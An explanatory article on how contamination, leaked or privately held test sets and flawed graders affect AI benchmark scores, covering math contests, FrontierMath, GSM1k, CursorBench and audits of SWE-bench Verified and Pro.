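R1's score of 70% corresponds to 21 of the 30 problems. If it solved all eight matched problems only by recalling them, it still solved 13 of the other 22, or 59%. By the same calculation, o3-mini solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%. This calculation probably overstates how much the matches helped, because most of the eight were among the easier problems, and a model that solves most of the exam would have solved many of them anyway.

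HMMT, a harder contest, gives a better answer to the objection, because only one of its problems had a match and o3-mini still equalled the top 1% of entrants. The search may have missed some matches, but it used the same method for AIME and HMMT. R1 scored only 41.7% on HMMT, far below the best entrants, so its AIME score overstated how well it compares with people on harder problems.

Rute (2025), in *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, asked whether anyone can write completely new contest problems. In the discussion that followed, Joseph Myers, who helped select problems for the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), replied that some similarity is unavoidable, particularly at AIME level. He argued that much of solving a problem is recognising an idea from an earlier one and working out how to use it. The IMO's selectors try to remove known problems, and in 2019 they rejected some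 that had appeared in journals in the 1930s and 1940s, but a few known problems have still been used over the years. Myers did not think this gave models an unfair advantage, since a student could have come across the same problem.

His argument is convincing for judging a contest but less so for judging understanding. Language models are trained on far more of the web than any student has read, so a matching problem that almost no student would know may be in every model's training data.

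### From final answers to proofs

Proof contests such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are harder to pass by recall or guesswork. Each has six problems worth 42 points in total. For MathArena, expert graders write a marking scheme, and then two of them separately mark each solution without knowing which model wrote it.

DeepSeek reported that R1's scores on the AMC and AIME were high enough for a student to qualify for the USAMO. But on the March 2025 USAMO, the best model available before the contest earned just under 5%, about 2 points out of 42. Scores then rose quickly.

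| Contest | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | March 2025 | Best model released before the contest | just under 5% |
| IMO 2025 | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in MathArena's test | 32% |
| IMO 2025 | July 2025 | Unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 83% |
| Putnam 2025 | December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with a proof-checking procedure | 86% |
| USAMO 2026 | March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% |
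| IMO 2026 | July 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 100% |

MathArena's IMO 2025 test is also a clean test for o3 and o4-mini, since both models were public by July. They scored 7 and 6 points out of 42, and the updated R1 scored 2.9. GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month, scored 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. Each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and then judged them in a knockout tournament to choose which one to submit. One grader looked through some of the unselected solutions and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this selection.

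In the same month, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models that the public could not yet use did far better. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that each earned 35 points, enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without the internet or other tools. The IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI had its model's solutions to the same problems marked outside the official process. Although the problems were new, Google's model had prepared for this type of exam. According to a Google statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, it had access to high-quality solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach IMO questions.

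The Putnam result is especially good evidence because the competition's official graders marked the solutions, using the same scheme as for students. The organizers gave MathArena the problems at the time of the contest, and MathArena submitted solutions from models available then. The graders knew that a machine had written the solutions, but not which model. DeepSeek's system scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human entrants.

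Language models did much of the marking for USAMO 2026, and human reviewers checked every solution. Three models marked each proof. If their marks differed by more than two points, each read the others' assessments and marked the proof again, and the lowest mark counted. Dekoninck and colleagues chose the lowest because language models tend to mark too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave its own proofs 85.7%, while people gave them 74.4%. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.6's proofs, which Gemini gave 66.1% and people gave 47.0%, so bias towards its own proofs cannot fully explain Gemini's high marks.

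By July 2026, the best systems could earn full marks at the IMO. A model from RedNote, the Chinese company behind the social network Xiaohongshu, scored all 42 points, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei's system also earned full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 students had a perfect score. The organisers gave companies the problems after the students had finished and set a deadline for the solutions, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each.

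### Whether models only matched answers

In the spring of 2025, the contrast between AIME and USAMO results seemed to show that models could reach correct answers without understanding why they were correct. There was also some direct evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes cited nonexistent theorems when it could not find a proof, and Grok 4 often gave an answer with almost no explanation.

But the contrast had other causes as well. USAMO problems are much harder than AIME problems, so a student who does well on the AIME may also score close to zero on the USAMO. Developers had also rewarded final answers in training, and DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning. MathArena's graders saw models box an entire proof or treat a request for a proof as if it called for a number. Low scores could therefore reflect a lack of practice in writing proofs as well as limited mathematical ability.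 To separate the two, someone would have had to grade the models' written solutions to AIME problems, where difficulty is not a factor.

Within a year, new results refuted the general claim that language models can only match answers. A model that only matches answers cannot write complete proofs for five or six new olympiad problems, and a rise from 5% to 98% is far too large for easier problems or lenient marking to explain. The claim may still have been largely true of particular models in early 2025, since the success of later models does not show that o1 or R1 reached their correct AIME answers through sound reasoning.

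A high AIME score doesn't guarantee good proofs in newer models either. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on AIME 2026 but scored 47% on USAMO 2026, half of GPT-5.4's score. Finding out whether a model can justify its answers still requires testing it on proofs.

The speed of the change also does not establish its cause. Developers may have found better general methods of reasoning, trained heavily on olympiad proofs, or done both. Google said it used theorem-proving data to train its 2025 model. A model can learn a great deal about proofs this way and still have narrower skills than we would expect of a person who won an olympiad medal.

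### Programming contests

Programming sites publish problems every week, so testers can compare scores by date over many more problems than AIME offers. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared. Testers can then plot a model's scores by month and look for a sudden fall around its training cut-off. The scores of DeepSeek's 2023 coding models fell suddenly on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards, while those of OpenAI's GPT models stayed fairly steady.

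This comparison also helps account for varying difficulty. If LeetCode had published harder problems that autumn, all the models should have done worse in the same months. A drop in one developer's models but not in another's is better evidence of contamination. The method works less well if a developer keeps adding recent problems to the training data, because the cut-off then moves closer to the release date and leaves few clean problems to test on.

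*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compares models with the medal thresholds of past programming contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the bronze threshold at five editions of the International Olympiad in Informatics and the silver threshold at one. The problems and many solutions were public before the test, so these results are weaker evidence of understanding than a medal at a new contest.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) used harder problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), and had olympiad medallists analyse the models' failures. In mid-2025 the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. The medallists found that models did well on problems that mainly require careful coding and poorly on those that depend on an unusual observation or complicated case analysis.

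AI systems did much better on new contests later that summer. In August 2025, OpenAI's system reached a gold-medal score at the IOI, where it would have ranked sixth among the human contestants. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, the championship for university teams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, and the best human team solved 11.

Different test conditions explain part of the difference from LiveCodeBench Pro. Its 0% came from single attempts by public models without tools, while the companies entered their strongest systems and could use far more computation per problem. The companies' results still show what AI systems could do on new problems, but a customer who used a standard model once would not have matched them.

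Programming contests never had a gap quite like the one between AIME and the USAMO, because a contest program has to work on hidden inputs.

### When contests become too easy

A contest stops being useful for comparing models when the best models solve nearly every problem. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT in 2026, and MathArena has since retired all its contest benchmarks.

Its replacements apply the same idea to research. For ArXivMath, a language model drafts questions from new mathematics papers, and a person checks them. Each answer must be in the paper, though some of the papers settle previously open questions. The researchers make a new set almost every month and retire each one after three months. They let models run code but block internet access, because a search could find the source paper.

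| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always do about equally well on problem sets from before and after their release, which suggests that contamination has had little effect on these scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from Moonshot AI, scored 18.5 points lower in October than in September, while GPT-6.1 Sol's score barely changed. With roughly 50 questions a month, the standard error of that drop is about 10 points, so it could be chance. Another month or two of questions would help determine whether it was.

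Models can also be trained on questions similar to those drawn from new research. The researchers used their method on older papers to produce almost 6,000 training questions, had a larger model answer them, and fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-2B on the answers. Its score rose by 2.8 points on new ArXivMath questions and by 10.6 points on a related test in which the model must decide whether a mathematical statement is true or false.

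## Using problems the developer has never seen

Contest organisers publish their problems soon after the contest, so each contest gives a clean test only once. Testers who want to reuse a set of problems have to write their own and keep them secret. A set that the model's developer cannot see is called a held-out set.

### How the secrecy works and fails

Usually an independent group pays experts to write the problems and stores the answers on its own computers. It runs each model itself, then publishes the total scores and a few sample problems.

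Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so to test one, the tester still has to send the problems to the company that isn't supposed to have them. The tester can keep the answers private, but the company could save the problems from its logs and pay people to solve them. Even if the company promises not to, outsiders can't check. A held-out set is safest the first time a tester uses it on a company's models.

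A tester can keep problems from an open model's developer by running the model on someone else's computers. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks to protect its problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Fireworks' service failed so often that Epoch tested the model on only 100 of the 290 problems in its main set.

Published scores also reveal information about the test, because a developer can use them, without seeing any of the problems, to pick the version of a model that scores highest.

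### GSM1k, a twin of a public benchmark

Testers can write unpublished problems that closely match a public benchmark and compare a model's scores on the two sets. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps. Other workers then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The 1,205 problems that remained, out of 2,108, make up GSM1k.

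The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers checked this. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets, but they solve so few of these problems that this check is weak.

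The researchers tested models in mid-2024, before the first reasoning models came out. In the table, a positive gap means a model did better on the public problems.

| Model family | Models | Gap with the usual prompt, in points | Gap with a second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3.4 to 6.4 | 0.5 to 4.2 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 | −0.5 to 5.0 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
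| CodeLlama | 11 | −0.7 to 4.5 | −0.4 to 5.6 |
| Gemma | 4 | −0.1 to 4.3 | 0.0 to 3.6 |
| Mistral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 | −1.7 to −0.8 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 | −2.4 to 0.6 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 | −1.4 to 3.5 |

The standard error of a gap is between 1 and 2 points for most of these models, so many of the individual gaps could be due to chance. The pattern within a family is more convincing. With the usual prompt, all six Phi models and nine of the ten Mistral models did better on GSM8K than on the new problems. But the gap also depends heavily on the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct's gap was 6.2 points with one prompt and 2.3 with the other, even though the model's memory of GSM8K was the same in both cases.

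Even the models with large gaps solved many new problems. Phi-2's score dropped from 56.6% to 50.4%, so it still solved about half of the problems in a set that could not have leaked into its training data.

The leading models showed almost no gap. Their developers may have filtered the data better, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

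The researchers also compared each model's gap with the probability it assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model trained from Mistral 7B had a gap of 7.2 points although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability and had almost no gap, even though their published training data contains a few GSM8K problems. The researchers suggest that some developers trained on problems similar to GSM8K's, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

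Like a new contest, a twin can't detect practice on ordinary problems of the same type, which raises both scores equally.

### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, was supposed to be a secret benchmark. Mathematicians wrote the problems, which range from undergraduate to research level, and a program can check each answer. The contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or use online editors. Many people assumed that no AI company would see the set.

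On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and its 25.2% score on FrontierMath. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that earlier versions had not mentioned the company and that many contributors had not known of its role.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post that the lack of openness was a mistake. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark or had access to most of it. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

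Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch had asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's role before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch admitted that it had not done so consistently.

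Besiroglu's reply had described the held-out set as if it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was honest, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the new set.

The dispute was partly about honesty towards the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused to help an AI company. The reliability of the score depends mainly on what OpenAI could do with the problems. One contributor said that even a written promise not to train on them would not be very reassuring, because outsiders could not check it and developers often train on data without noticing.

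A developer can also benefit without training on the problems. It can run every experimental model on them and keep the changes that raise the score. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* adds that the developer could use the problems to check a second model that grades the steps of a solution, and then use that grader in training. None of this is evidence that OpenAI did either. Its employees described FrontierMath as a strongly held-out set.

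### Two scores for o3

In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released, and it scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The 15-point gap is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Epoch offered several possible reasons. OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer, or used a better scaffold, the software that runs a model's code and feeds back the results. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The released o3 used less computation than the version announced in December. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

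The change in problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the original 180 problems, o3 would have solved only 16% of those, assuming Epoch's larger set still contained nearly all of them. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the scaffold or the amount of computation.

The gap is also poor evidence of contamination. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions in both sets, so a model that had trained on them should have done well in Epoch's test too. For the same reason, o3's 10% score in Epoch's test does not prove that it hadn't trained on the problems. Showing that requires comparing its scores on problems that OpenAI had with its scores on problems that OpenAI did not have.

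### Scores on visible and hidden problems

Epoch AI has published such comparisons for later models. It divides FrontierMath into Tiers 1–3, the main set, and Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions, but not the other 20 problems or their solutions.

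The table combines results from that post with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In the GPT-5 Pro row, a problem counts as solved if the model solved it in either of two runs.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
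| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the hidden problems, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. The three results are not independent, because the models attempted the same problems and have much in common.

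On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better where OpenAI had the solutions. The standard error of that difference is

SE = √(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53) = 0.075,

or 7.5 points, so the 95% range runs from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. The result is compatible with no contamination at all and with quite a lot. OpenAI also had the text of the 53 problems, so it could have had them solved. The Tier 4 comparison is cleaner but even smaller.

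Both comparisons assume that the visible and hidden problems are equally hard. If the 20 hidden Tier 4 problems are easier, a model could gain from leaked solutions and still do worse on the visible problems. Epoch could check this by splitting the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models in the same way, since neither company has access to the problems. If their models also scored 30 points higher on the hidden problems, the difference would be due to difficulty and would be little evidence of whether access helped OpenAI's models.

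Secret problems can also overlap with public mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint, so the problem was easier than intended. Epoch's rules allow models to search for papers.

### A corrected test and a score of 98%

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a second version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

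Earlier scores were therefore probably too low. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, or 38%. If errors made 19 of the 48 impossible to get right, it had solved 18 of the other 29, or 62%. The true figure is probably between the two, because right answers to some of the faulty problems may still have been marked correct.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98% on Tier 4. The corrected version of Tier 4 has 41 unpublished problems, so the more precise score of 97.6% means that Astra solved 40. The software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic's models, in which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% (36 problems) and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% (30 problems).

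OpenAI's access to solutions cannot explain Astra's score. Epoch held out 20 Tier 4 problems and later removed only 7 from the whole tier, so at least 13 of the 41 should be problems that OpenAI was never given. Astra failed at most one of them. Anthropic had no access to any of the problems, and its best model in the comparison still solved seven out of eight. Either company could have kept problems from earlier tests on its servers, but it would also have needed to work out the answers to research-level problems that hardly any earlier model could solve.

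Heavy practice on other difficult problems could still have contributed to these scores.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If leaked problems were the main reason for rising scores, models should take longer to master private benchmarks than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this difference in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, their saturation index is

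S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE and SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n).

The index is near 1 when the top five scores are close together compared with the noise, and near 0 when they are far apart. On a test with 400 questions, top scores of 95% and 92% give an index of 0.86, but they would give 0.05 if the researchers divided by the usual n instead of √n. They chose √n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. When they switched to n, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same one of five saturation categories.

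By the researchers' measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7. Private benchmarks did not differ meaningfully from public ones, and the researchers reject the idea that hiding the test questions prevents saturation. A benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects in their full statistical model. When age was considered alone, its trend was modest and not statistically significant.

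The comparison between private and public benchmarks is weak because only 4 of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The study also used scores from a single point in time, so it did not measure how fast each benchmark saturated. And a developer can have a copy of a benchmark that is withheld from the public, as happened with FrontierMath.

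Saturation is also an indirect sign of contamination. The saturation index compares the best models' scores, so it can be high even when they all score 40%. If only one of them has trained on the answers, its lead makes the benchmark look less saturated.

So the study is only weak evidence against contamination as the main cause of progress. If private benchmarks do saturate as fast as public ones, models may be getting better at the tasks. Developers may also train models on similar problems, since they can know a test's subject and format without seeing its questions, or they may keep the model versions that score best. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated optimisation against a fixed test as an explanation, but say their data cannot establish the cause. Small tests also saturate sooner, because the differences between good models soon become smaller than the noise. The results for GSM1k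 and Tier 4 are more informative because they compare the same model on problems with different levels of exposure.

### Cursor's code in Grok 4.5's training data

A private benchmark can leak inside the company that owns it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, developed Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI and also runs CursorBench, a private test of coding models. Epoch AI describes its tasks as ambiguous requests involving several files, which Cursor takes from real sessions with its tool.

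Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. It said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, but that the exact impact was unclear. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the post, removed the code from the data for future models, and began a larger update of the benchmark. However, a caption on Cursor's product page still listed CursorBench among Grok 4.5's results.

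Cursor did not explain how the code helped. If some tasks come from work on Cursor itself, the copy might contain the finished change that a task asks for. Even if it doesn't, the copy would help the model locate code in an otherwise unfamiliar project, which is a large part of the work in a task with several files. To measure the effect, Cursor could compare Grok's lead over other models on tasks that involve Cursor's code with its lead on the rest.

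Removing the code does not remove every advantage, because Grok 4.5 also trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how people and AI agents use the tool. CursorBench takes its tasks from the same kind of sessions, so Grok 4.5 trained on more material similar to the test than its competitors could, even if the data included none of the test tasks. Cursor reports that a later model, Grok 4.7, scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1, but a score on a new version cannot show how much the leak raised the earlier score.

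### What secrecy costs

Cursor's disclosure was useful because outsiders could not have found the leak without the training data or the test. If the benchmark had been public, they could at least have given the model the opening lines of some tasks and asked it to complete them.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. FrontierMath had been in use for well over a year before Epoch's review found how many problems were faulty. Research-level problems are difficult to check, but thousands of readers would probably have found some of the errors sooner. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to show more people the problems that OpenAI owns.

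Testers can recover some of this openness without publishing the whole set. Epoch has released 12 FrontierMath problems, along with its instructions to the models and complete records of the models' attempts at them. Zhang and colleagues gave GSM1k's peer reviewers the full set in confidence and promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three open models from different families reached 95%. They also kept back a few finished problems that they had never sent to any company, in case GSM1k leaked through the companies' servers.

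It matters who runs a test, as well as who can read it. Epoch's test of o3 gave readers a second score to compare with OpenAI's, but Epoch depended on OpenAI for money. xAI also paid Epoch to test Grok 4, under terms that left Epoch free to publish any result. Readers have to trust Epoch on this, whereas anyone can rerun MathArena's tests on contest problems once the contest is over.

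## Checking the grader and the test environment in coding

A software repair score can be misleading if the tests are faulty or the model found the finished repair in the project's files or online. SWE-bench is a good example because its tasks are public and several teams have checked them in detail.

### What a SWE-bench task contains

Each task starts from a problem that programmers have already fixed. The model gets the issue (the bug report or request) and the project's repository (its code and other files) as it was before the fix. The fix came in a pull request, a set of changes that the project's maintainers reviewed and accepted. The changes to the program are the gold patch, and the changes to the project's tests supply the hidden tests.

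The grader runs tests on the model's code and doesn't compare it with the gold patch, so a different repair can get full credit. But programmers wrote those tests to check one particular repair, and the tests sometimes reject other correct repairs.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. Epoch AI was once confident that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

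### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be so flawed that even an excellent programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

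| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests accept only one way of writing the repair | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the issue does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams of a program to include type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made the change added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If a model writes a correct fix but calls its function `read_type_hint`, the tests stop with an error before they check anything.

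In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues with the same function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch's estimate. The true share may be higher, because the engineers did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Tasks whose tests accept bad code would most likely be among those.

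### Why a flawed test rewards memory

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good programmer who has not seen the Pylint repair would choose the name `get_annotation` one time in 50, while a model that remembers the repair always uses it. The model is then 50 times as likely to pass. On a sound task that a good programmer solves 80% of the time, remembering the repair makes a pass only 1.25 times as likely. Flawed tasks therefore mostly measure whether a model has seen the repair rather than how well it programs.

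OpenAI found signs of this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but either way, information about Django's later code helped it pass.

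Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6.0 percentage points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI above 96%. Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks, and only 418 are not flawed, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have reproduced fixes from its training data or looked them up. It may also have become better at predicting what a project's programmers would do, or OpenAI's reviewers may have wrongly judged some tasks impossible.

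Outsiders can't easily find out which, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. With a list of the flawed tasks, anyone could compare a model's scores on the sound and flawed ones. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish such an audit trail, along with a second score on the cleaner tasks.

### Models that remember the fixes

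OpenAI also tested directly whether models had memorized the tasks, extending the completion tests that researchers use on mathematics problems. GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 could see the gold patch (the reference solution), a separate judge model checked whether it had revealed too much in the strongest examples of apparent memorization.

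All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given a task's number and part of a sentence from the issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition that the fix had added to Django's login code. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid Django usernames from little more than the task number. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the code that the fix had removed. This last example is weaker evidence because GPT-5's question had already revealed what the fix was meant to stop, so Claude needed to know only the code from before the fix.

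OpenAI gave examples but did not report how many tasks each model remembered. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in four smaller or older models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece and noted when a model mentioned specific details they had not yet shown it. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks. Some of these details may have been good guesses, since a programmer who knows Django can often tell which file a bug is in. But on more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests.

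### Disguising the repository

To measure how much familiarity contributes to the score, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects. They rewrote the issues, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. They also renamed files, functions and classes throughout. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the hidden tests stayed the same.

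| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the 300 tasks with most signs of memory | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Rewriting only the issue lowered the models' scores by at most 2 points, while changing only the names lowered them by 6 to 7. The models also took many more steps on the disguised projects, and over 80% of the extra steps were spent looking around the code. In one Django task, the model took 217 steps instead of 37 and made the same repair.

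New names can make a project harder for anyone, because a programmer can guess what a class does from the name `QuerySet` but not from `LedgerSuite`. As a control, the researchers disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.3% with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise lowers scores only where the model knows the original. But the control is too small to establish this. The disguise cost GPT-5.4-mini about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same loss on the new tasks would be four or five of its 19 successes, about one standard error.

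Even if lost familiarity explains the whole drop, the models kept at least three-quarters of their scores. Some of that familiarity was ordinary knowledge of well-known software, which is useful to anyone who works on Django.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Its tasks require longer fixes, and each includes human-written requirements that supplement the issue. OpenAI had found fewer signs that models had memorized its tasks, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

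Five months later, the company withdrew the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 (34.1% of the benchmark) to be broken.

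Many of the faults were the same as in SWE-bench Verified, where tests were too strict or checked unstated requirements. Other tasks had misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for a single space where the hidden test expects two. A model can pass that test by remembering the original code but not by following the instructions.

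Some tests had the opposite fault and accepted incomplete repairs. One task asks for a new cache (a store of recently used data), but its tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never saves or returns anything would pass.

### What a score above 70% means

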